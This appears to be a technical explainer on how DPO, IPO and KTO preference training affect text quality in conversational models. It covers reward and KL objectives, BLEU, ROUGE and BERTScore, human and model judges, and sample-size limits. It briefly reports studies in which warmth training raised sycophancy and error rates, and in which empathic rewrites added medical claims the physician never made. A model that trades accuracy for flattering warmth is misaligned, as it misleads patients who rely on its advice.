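# Preference-optimisation objectives and text quality: how DPO, IPO and KTO compare in conversational language models

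## What preference training changes and what it should leave alone

Preference training is a late stage in building a conversational language model. The developer starts with a model that can already answer questions, collects examples of better and worse answers, and adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for traits that people recognise easily but find hard to specify, such as tone, tact or keeping to instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the target as largely style, together with "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Objectives for this training include direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). All of them act on the probabilities of whole responses, so training for a warmer tone can also change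 the facts a model states, its fluency and the variety of its responses.

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (Tsai and Chen, 2025) includes a question from a patient whose eardrum ruptured seven years ago. A doctor has told the patient that it healed with a lot of scarring, and the patient asks why it still hurts. The doctor's online reply explains only that the eardrum resembles skin and heals as cut skin does. A warmer reply beside it calls the worry understandable, explains that scar tissue can cause discomfort, suggests another examination and advises the patient to avoid loud noises. Most patients would probably prefer the warmer reply, but it also contains advice that the doctor never gave, and measuring warmth cannot show whether that advice is good.

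Warmth is the targeted behaviour here, the trait the developer wants to increase. Text quality covers the rest of what makes a reply good: fluency, coherence, relevance, accuracy and variety. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, measured the two separately on 163 exchanges between prostate-surgery patients and their physicians. Language models edited the physicians' replies for empathy, and an automatic checker compared the medical facts before and after. Fact recall is the share of the physician's facts that survive the edit, and fact precision is the share of facts in the edited reply that the original supports. As the editing prompt went from "empathic" to "high" to "extreme" empathy, precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 to 0.78, while recall stayed stable. The warmer edits kept about as many of the physician's facts but added more claims the physician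 had not made. Nobody trained a model in this experiment, so the tension between warmth and accuracy can arise without preference training.

### Probability and imitation

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

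$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a three-token reply has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the reply has probability 0.04. These products become tiny as replies get longer, so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the step probabilities instead: −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely reply. Long replies tend to score lower than short ones because they have more terms to add.

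Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of example responses, token by token, until the model imitates them. The developer of the medical chatbot could have the curt replies rewritten in a kinder tone and train on the rewritten versions. However, SFT only provides examples of what to write. As Lambert explains, preference methods work on the response as a whole and add negative examples of the kind of response the model should avoid.

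### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses to it, one chosen and one rejected. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates both responses and a person picks the better one. Tsai and Chen instead used a language model's soothing rewrite as the chosen response and the doctor's original reply as the rejected one. This saves the expense of human labelling, but besides warmth, the two texts can differ in length, phrasing and advice, and the rejected text may contain sound medicine. The pair doesn't show which of these differences the developer cares about.

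To turn choices into something a model can optimise, most methods borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

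The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%.

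The assumption that a single score per reply can account for preferences is a strong one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. A patient might prefer reply A to B and B to C because the preferred reply is warmer each time, but still prefer C to A because A contains an obvious mistake. No set of single scores can reproduce that cycle. Even without cycles, a single reward number combines warmth and accuracy using whatever weighting the people or rules behind the labels applied.

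### Reward, minus a penalty for drift

Given a reward, the developer could simply train the model to maximise it. In practice the usual objective also charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

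The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and replies $y$ that the model generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the trained model differs from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's own replies, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

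A toy example shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose only two replies exist, a curt one with reward 0 and a warm one with reward 1, and the reference model gives the warm one 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference model is to give the warm reply about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for drifting is so small that the best model gives the warm reply more than 99.9% of the time and loses almost all variety.

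The KL penalty is the only part of this objective that protects qualities the reward doesn't measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it to keep text coherent and on topic while labellers judged style. The labellers compared short continuations of book excerpts for positive sentiment or vivid description. With 5,000 comparisons per style, people preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. In a companion experiment with an automatic sentiment reward, letting the model drift further from the original increased the reward but made the text less natural.

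KL divergence is only a rough safeguard for quality, though, because it measures changes in probability regardless of their consequences. If the reference model assigned two drug doses almost equal probability, switching from the right one to the wrong one adds very little to the divergence, whereas a harmless but unusual greeting may add a good deal. Staying close to the reference model also doesn't correct any faults it already had.

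### The log-ratio and the margin

The log-ratio of a response, which is the quantity inside the KL average, is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, but the subtraction removes most of this effect because both terms are for the same text, leaving the change due to training. The margin is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The table gives invented log-probabilities for one preference pair under two trained models.

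| | Reference model | Model A | Log-ratio, A | Model B | Log-ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (warm) reply | −42 | −40 | +2 | −44 | −2 |
| Rejected (curt) reply | −30 | −33 | −3 | −37 | −7 |
| Margin | | | 5 | | 5 |

Both models end with a margin of 5. Model A makes the warm reply about seven times as likely as before ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Model B makes it about seven times less likely, and reaches the same margin only because it lowers the probability of the curt reply even more. The probability that both replies lost under Model B has gone to other texts, and the pair contains no information about whether those texts are any good.

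DPO applies a logistic loss to the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. This loss always falls as the margin widens, but by less and less. IPO instead uses a squared loss that pulls the margin towards a fixed target. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

### Behaviour, quality and overall preference

After training the medical model, its developer will want to know whether it is warmer, whether its medical advice and prose are as good as before, and whether patients would prefer it. Researchers often combine the answers into one score, or answer one question and imply answers to the rest.

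Warmth is the easiest change to demonstrate. In the studies pooled by the meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, chatbot replies scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians' replies for empathy. That is a large gap, but only in empathy; the meta-analysis treats the quality of the information separately.

Whether a developer detects a loss of quality depends heavily on which tests they run. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used SFT to make five models warmer, training them on replies that a language model had rewritten under instructions to preserve their exact meaning. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by about 7.4 points on average across four factual tests. Yet the warm models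 did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model's MMLU score dropped. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, neutral style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This suggests that fine-tuning itself probably didn't cause the warm models' losses, although the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of loss in preference training the "alignment tax", which it defines as a drop in performance, relative to the SFT model, that accompanies gains on the alignment objective.

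Overall preference does not settle whether an answer is correct, because people often cannot spot wrong answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Expert readers do better. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, who ranged from beginner to expert, preferred physicians' advice on medicines to a chatbot's in at least 97% of 70 cases, and all three found more factual errors in the chatbot's replies. Their agreement on which reply was better was almost perfect (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but their agreement on which replies contained errors was only 0.49. Close agreement on preference therefore does not guarantee reliable factual judgements.

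Results also depend on who judges the answers. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians considered doctors' answers on inflammatory bowel disease more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients considered ChatGPT's more accurate. A win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons that a system wins, therefore means little unless readers know who made the comparisons and what they could check.

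### Comparing two models on behaviour and quality together

Keeping the behaviour and quality scores separate makes some comparisons easy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one. Suppose three models have warmth scores of 60, 70 and 80 and fact precision of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.80. The second dominates the first because it is warmer and equally precise. The third is warmer than the second but less precise, so neither dominates the other. Whether the extra warmth is worth the lost precision depends on how much harm an unsupported medical claim can do.

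Luo and colleagues found such a trade-off. They compared physicians' own replies with edits under a tightly constrained prompt, edits under a looser prompt, and replies that a model wrote from the patient's question alone. In that order, factual agreement with the physician fell and empathy rose, so none of the four was better than another on both measures. On general medical questions, fact precision was 0.93 for the constrained edits, 0.89 for the looser ones and 0.40 for the replies written from scratch. The last figure looks worse than it is because the model had never seen the physician's answer, and a reply can differ from that answer and still be medically sound. The checker is also imperfect. Two reviewers examined the facts it had flagged as additions in one set of edits and confirmed 84% of them, so gaps of one or two hundredths in such a score should not decide a ranking.

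Comparing training objectives is harder than comparing finished models, because each objective can produce many models. A lower $\beta$ or a longer run usually produces more of the intended behaviour but also more drift. If a study trains one DPO model and one KTO model, and the DPO model is warmer and less accurate, the difference may only reflect a stronger training setting. Rafailov and colleagues addressed this by tracing the frontier between reward and drift. On a film-review task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, they made 22 training runs across several methods and settings, and recorded reward and KL divergence after every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward at every level of drift than PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this work.

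Their second axis was KL divergence, but a model can stay close to its reference model and still write badly. For a medical chatbot, the second axis has to measure quality directly, such as by fact precision or an expert's error count, at several settings of each objective. The frontiers for two objectives may well cross, in which case one would suit a developer who wants a slightly kinder model and the other a developer who wants a much kinder one.

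## How text quality is measured: word overlap and human judges

The easiest way to score the quality of a model's reply is to compare it with a reference, a reply that a person wrote to the same prompt. (This is unrelated to the reference model used in training.) Overlap metrics, of which BLEU and ROUGE are the best known, count the words or word sequences that the two texts share. BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. Two good translations or summaries of the same text usually share more words than two good replies to the same message in a conversation.

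### Counting shared words

BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each length $n$, it takes the share of n-grams in the reply that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(h_g(\text{reply}),\; h_g(\text{reference})\big)}{\sum_{g} h_g(\text{reply})}$$

Here $g$ runs over the different n-grams of length $n$ in the reply, and $h_g$ counts how often $g$ occurs in a text. Taking the smaller of the two counts stops a reply from earning credit for "dentist" ten times when the reference contains it once. BLEU then combines the shares for lengths one to four:

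$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - L_{\text{reference}}/L_{\text{reply}}}\big)\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of any reply shorter than the reference, where $L$ is length in words. Without it, a reply of one safe phrase could score perfectly. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, add up the matches and the totals over a whole test set before dividing, so BLEU is mainly a score for a system and only a rough one for a single reply. In their French and Spanish experiments, short n-grams tracked adequacy (whether the translation has the right content) better, and long n-grams tracked fluency better.

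Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of metrics for summaries. The one that dialogue researchers often use, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reply gives precision $P$, and dividing by the length of the reference gives recall $R$. With equal weight on the two,

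$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{L_{\text{reply}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{L_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose a user complains of toothache and the reference is "You should see a dentist this week". Response A is "You should see a dentist next year". Five of its seven words match, in order, so precision and recall are both 5/7 and ROUGE-L is 0.71. Response B is "That sounds painful. Please book an appointment with a dentist soon". Only "a dentist" matches, which is 2 of 11 words, and ROUGE-L is 0.22. The gap is even wider on BLEU, where Response A gets 0.61 and Response B gets zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference and this makes the whole product zero. (Many implementations add a small constant to avoid this.) Response A scores much higher on both metrics even though it tells someone in pain to wait a year, because the metrics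 give "next year" no more weight than any other two words.

### Comparing meaning and predictability

BERTScore gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. A language model called BERT, or one of its relatives, turns every token into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between token $i$ of the reply and token $j$ of the reference is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. For a reply of $m$ tokens and a reference of $n$ tokens,

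$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Response B should score higher here, since "soon" is related to "this week". But "next year" is also related to "this week", because both say when to go, so recommending the delay may lower Response A's score very little. *BERTScore* (2019) recommends the $F$ score for translation and reports that no configuration clearly beat all the others, so a BERTScore figure is hard to interpret unless researchers name the underlying model.

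Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, without matching any words. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The three-token reply in the previous section had a log-probability of −3.22, which gives a perplexity of about 2.9. This means the average uncertainty at each token was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

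Researchers use perplexity in two ways, and both can mislead after preference training. The first measures how well the trained model predicts human-written replies. This perplexity can rise simply because training has shifted the model towards a warmer style than those writers used. The second uses another model to score the trained model's own replies, as a rough check on fluency. This check exposes garbled text but can miss factual errors, because a reply that wrongly says "next year" is as fluent as one that correctly says "this week". It also usually gives a stock phrase a better score than an apt but unusual one. Neither perplexity nor the matching metrics measure variety, which requires comparing a model's replies with each other.

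### Many good replies, one reference

These metrics work poorly for dialogue because one message can have many good replies with little in common. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone suggesting a trip to the cinema. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something more active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. The model's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is zero. Better matching of synonyms wouldn't help much, because the two replies mean different things.

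Liu and colleagues tested how closely the metrics agreed with people on casual Twitter conversations and technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. For each kind, they took 20 conversations with five candidate replies each, and 25 volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues then computed rank correlations, which are 1 when a metric and the raters put the replies in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On Twitter, the best metric, BLEU restricted to one- and two-word sequences, reached 0.36, while ROUGE-L reached 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The volunteers were consistent with each other, as the ratings of two randomly chosen groups of them correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets.

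The study also tested older embedding metrics that, unlike BERTScore, used a fixed embedding for each word. In one conversation, a person says they have never felt sadder, and a candidate reply expresses happiness for them. The older metrics scored this reply highly, but people scored it poorly. BERTScore has better embeddings, but it still compares only the reply and the reference, without the preceding conversation.

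These results are very different from those in translation. Papineni and colleagues, also using a single reference, reported a correlation of 0.98 between BLEU and English speakers' judgements of Arabic–English translations. Part of the difference is that they scored the whole output of each of five translation sources, two of them human, while Liu and colleagues scored individual replies. Errors on individual sentences tend to cancel out over a whole corpus.

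Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, apply the same averaging to dialogue. They collected 2,114 Twitter exchanges and found extra references for them, about 3.6 per exchange, by searching for similar exchanges and keeping the replies that people rated as suitable. In all seven comparisons between systems, human judges preferred the one with the higher BLEU score. Yet human replies scored only 6.08 out of 100 when compared with the other accepted replies to the same message, while random replies scored 0.33. BLEU can therefore detect differences between systems when there are thousands of exchanges and several references, but a low score for dialogue does not mean the writing is bad. The search also favoured references that resembled the original reply, which probably made BLEU look somewhat better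 than it would with a broader set.

The systems of 2015 and 2016 were far less fluent than current models, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But a prompt can still have many good replies, and later work found a weak correlation even for paraphrases, where the meaning is supposed to stay fixed. Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *PersoDPO*, leave BLEU and ROUGE out of their study of persona-based dialogue because these metrics mainly capture surface similarity. They instead use four automatic metrics for coherence and persona fit, but two of these, both meant to reflect coherence, rank the models in opposite orders. A standard DPO model scores 0.98 on one and 0.21 on the other, while the model trained with their DPO variant scores 0.70 and 0.30. The same four metrics also helped select the variant's training pairs, so its gains on them partly show that the training improved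 what it was meant to improve, and are weaker evidence that readers would like the replies more.

### The choice of reference

Returning to the toothache, suppose the person writing the reference had happened to put "Please book an appointment with a dentist soon". The advice is much the same, but the ranking reverses:

| | Reference: "You should see a dentist this week" | Reference: "Please book an appointment with a dentist soon" |
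|---|---|---|
| Response A ("next year"), ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Response B ("soon"), ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Response A, BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |
| Response B, BLEU | 0 | 0.68 |

In preference training, word-overlap scores can depend heavily on which reference the developer chooses. There are often two candidates, such as the doctor's reply and the soothing rewrite in Tsai and Chen's medical pairs. If the developer scores the trained model against the doctors' replies, each added sentence of comfort lowers precision, and quality seems to have fallen. If the developer uses the soothing rewrites instead, the same sentences raise the score and quality seems to have improved, but that score mostly measures the behaviour the training targeted.

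Length alone can have a similar effect. In the Twitter data of Liu and colleagues, the average single-word overlap score was 0.17 when the reply and the reference were close in length and 0.10 when they differed by six words or more. Human ratings for the two groups were almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57. Training that makes replies longer can therefore lower an overlap score without making the replies worse.

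### Ratings, comparisons and agreement

Human judges can rate each reply alone or choose between two. Ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, are most useful when judges score different qualities separately, because a single overall score can hide a trade-off between warmth and accuracy. However, judges may use the scale differently and give different scores to replies they consider equally good.

Pairwise comparison avoids that problem. A judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and the results give each model a win rate. Sordoni and colleagues showed the two replies in random order, in case judges favoured whichever came first, and had five people judge each pair. But a win rate is only relative, so a model can win 70% of comparisons even when both models write badly. The win rate also depends on how researchers count ties. A system with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses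 has a win rate of 40% if ties count as losses, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 67% if the researcher drops them.

Researchers usually check whether judges agree with each other. Simple percentages can flatter them, since two people who almost always give the same answer will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors each flag 10% of a chatbot's replies as containing an error, and give the same verdict on 90% of replies. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

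Liu and colleagues excluded two raters whose kappa with the others was below 0.2, and they report a median kappa of about 0.55, which is moderate agreement. Even so, the average ratings of the two random groups of raters correlated at about 0.95. Averaging over about a dozen people removes much of the individual noise, but not the errors that raters share, such as failing to recognise unsound medical advice.

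### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a person. The researcher gives it the conversation, one or two replies and a list of criteria, and it returns a verdict, often with a short reason. It needs no reference text and can take the conversation into account, which removes two of the main problems with overlap metrics. It is also practical to run on a whole test set. But model judges have their own biases. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions length, position, style and model family as possible sources. A model judge biased towards long replies will give a model higher scores for writing more, whether or not the extra text is useful.

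Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, used both kinds of judge on the same DPO-trained system. Their dataset, TACT, contains conversations that move between small talk and tasks such as booking a train. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on it with SFT, then applied DPO with 3,009 preference pairs. In one example, a user who needs to arrive by 16:15 says they enjoy seeing fields and villages from the train. The SFT model ignores the remark and suggests a train at 05:09. The DPO model agrees with the user, then recommends a train that leaves at 13:09 and arrives at 14:54.

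Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model judge, compared each system's replies with GPT-4o's on the full test set. It judged sensibleness, specificity, interest and smooth transitions, and could declare a tie. The SFT model won 23.2% of these comparisons and the DPO model won 40.9%. When the researchers repeated the training on two other models, DPO also raised the win rate, from 30.2% to 46.2% on a smaller Llama and from 33.6% to 42.6% on a Qwen model. Task performance hardly changed. The first DPO model identified the user's intent correctly in 96.0% of the relevant turns, compared with 96.4% before DPO.

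Ten people then compared the DPO model with GPT-4o on 77 of the dialogues, and preferred the DPO model in 70.1% of them.

The figures from people and the model judge measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that people liked the system far more. People had to pick a winner on each criterion, and could produce an overall tie only by splitting two against two. Yoon and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap, but it could explain all of it. If the model judge had declared ties in about 42% of comparisons and losses in 17%, the DPO model would have won 70% of those with a winner, the same as with people. People also saw only a small subset of the dialogues.

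Yoon and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge because it was independent of all the models under evaluation, but Gemini had also decided which response was the chosen one in each DPO training pair. The DPO model had therefore learned from its judge's preferences, and its rise from 23.2% to 40.9% may partly reflect that. The human result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that DPO produced replies people like, even though its sample is much smaller. It can't show how much DPO added, however, because the people did not judge the SFT model. Yoon and colleagues also give no agreement statistic for the ten human judges.

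### Good turns and good conversations

Most of these methods score one reply at a time, and most preference pairs also compare single replies. Song and colleagues tested whether good single turns make a good conversation. They had 16 systems play characters in simulated private chats in Chinese, with 100 cases per system. A model judge, Qwen3.5-397B, checked every turn for qualities such as natural style, length and rhythm. It then checked the whole dialogue for consistency with earlier facts, fit with the characters' relationship, and whether the conversation progressed.

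The single-turn and whole-dialogue checks ranked the systems very differently. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning had the highest average scores of all 16 systems for natural style, concision and rhythm. It passed all the single-turn checks on 83.6% of its turns, but all the whole-dialogue checks in only 39.8% of valid dialogues. GPT-5.5 passed the single-turn checks slightly less often, at 80.4%, but passed the whole-dialogue checks 90% of the time. The Qwen model's main weakness was memory. It stayed consistent with the context, without repeating questions or confusing facts, in 49% of dialogues, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5.

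Training improved both of the small model's pass rates, but its average scores were mixed. Between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, its average turn score rose from 0.966 to 0.983, while its average whole-dialogue score fell from 0.871 to 0.865. A developer who looked only at single replies would have seen a clear improvement and missed this decline.

All these scores come from one model judge, with no human ratings to check them. The same judge supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, and it belongs to the same family as the models that Song and colleagues trained. These problems should mostly have raised the small model's scores, so they do little to explain its poor results on whole dialogues. Song and colleagues did not train with DPO, IPO or KTO, so their study can't show which of those objectives is safest, but its results are a good reason to test any of them on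 complete conversations.

### What a hundred comparisons can show

Every win rate comes from a sample. If a system wins a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, an approximate 95% interval for its true win rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 50 wins in 100 comparisons, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. For the 77 human comparisons in the TACT study, the interval runs from about 60% to 80%. That is enough to conclude that people preferred the DPO model to GPT-4o, but the size of the preference remains uncertain.

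The width of the confidence interval matters most when a study finds no significant difference. Suppose a developer asks judges whether a model writes better before or after preference training, and they split evenly over 100 pairs. The developer will report no significant difference in quality, though the result is also compatible with the new model losing three comparisons out of five. If the new model's true win rate were 45%, a test with 100 comparisons would detect the decline less than one time in five.

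To show that quality was preserved, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then collect enough comparisons to rule out a larger one. If the lowest acceptable win rate is 45%, 400 evenly split comparisons are barely enough, because the confidence interval runs from about 45% to 55%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many comparisons. Sordoni and colleagues had five judgements on each of up to 2,114 pairs, which gave margins of about one point and let them detect a preference of 1.5 points. But judgements of the same pair, or of turns from the same conversation, are not fully independent, so the simple formula overstates the precision of such studies.

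Detecting rare failures requires even larger samples. If an expert reads 100 of a medical chatbot's replies and finds no dangerous advice, as many as 3% of all its replies could still contain some.

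## Direct preference optimisation: the loss and what it pushes

Before DPO, developers usually fitted a separate reward model to people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's replies score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the language model generates no new text during training. Xiao and colleagues note that the older procedure keeps four models in memory at once, whereas DPO needs only the model being trained and the reference model.

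### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective given earlier, which rewards good replies and charges for drift from the reference model. If the reward $r$ were known, the best possible model would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

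Each reply keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no model does better, write the objective for a single prompt as

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$. In the earlier toy example with $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.8 for the curt reply and $0.2e \approx 0.54$ for the warm one. Their sum, $Z$, is about 1.34, so the warm reply's probability is $0.54/1.34$, or about 40%.

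A real model cannot use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For the warm reply in the toy example, the two parts are 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to the original reward of 1.

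The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and the probability that people prefer the chosen response depends only on $\beta$ and the margin. The last step is to put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

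$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin, with the two log-ratios combined into a single logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the preference pairs.

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the trained model can represent any policy. The second assumption fails for real networks. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a model with a limited number of parameters can represent only some reward functions, so it may never reach $\pi^*$, however long it trains.

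### The running example and the gradient

Model A from the first section has a log-ratio of +2 for the warm, chosen reply and −3 for the curt, rejected one, so the margin $m$ is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, $\beta m$ is 0.5 and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the implied probability that a person would prefer the warm reply. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the margin was zero.

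The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the other way:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed difference pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales each pair's update. It is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering, so pairs the model misorders count most. In the example, the weight is 0.378.

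| Margin | Loss ($\beta = 0.1$) | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At a margin of 50 there is little left to gain, but the loss still falls as the margin grows and never reaches zero. The next section discusses the argument that DPO therefore overfits nearly certain preferences.

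The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities contribute nothing to the bracketed difference. It affects training only through the weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. DPO therefore has no term that pulls the model back towards the reference when it drifts. As Raheja and Pochhi put it, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not on the way there. Model B, which reached the same margin by making both replies less likely, has the same loss and the same weight as Model A. (A later section covers this likelihood displacement.)

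Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without any such weight. It keeps lowering the rejected response's log-probability even if that response is already very unlikely. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

### What β does in theory and in practice

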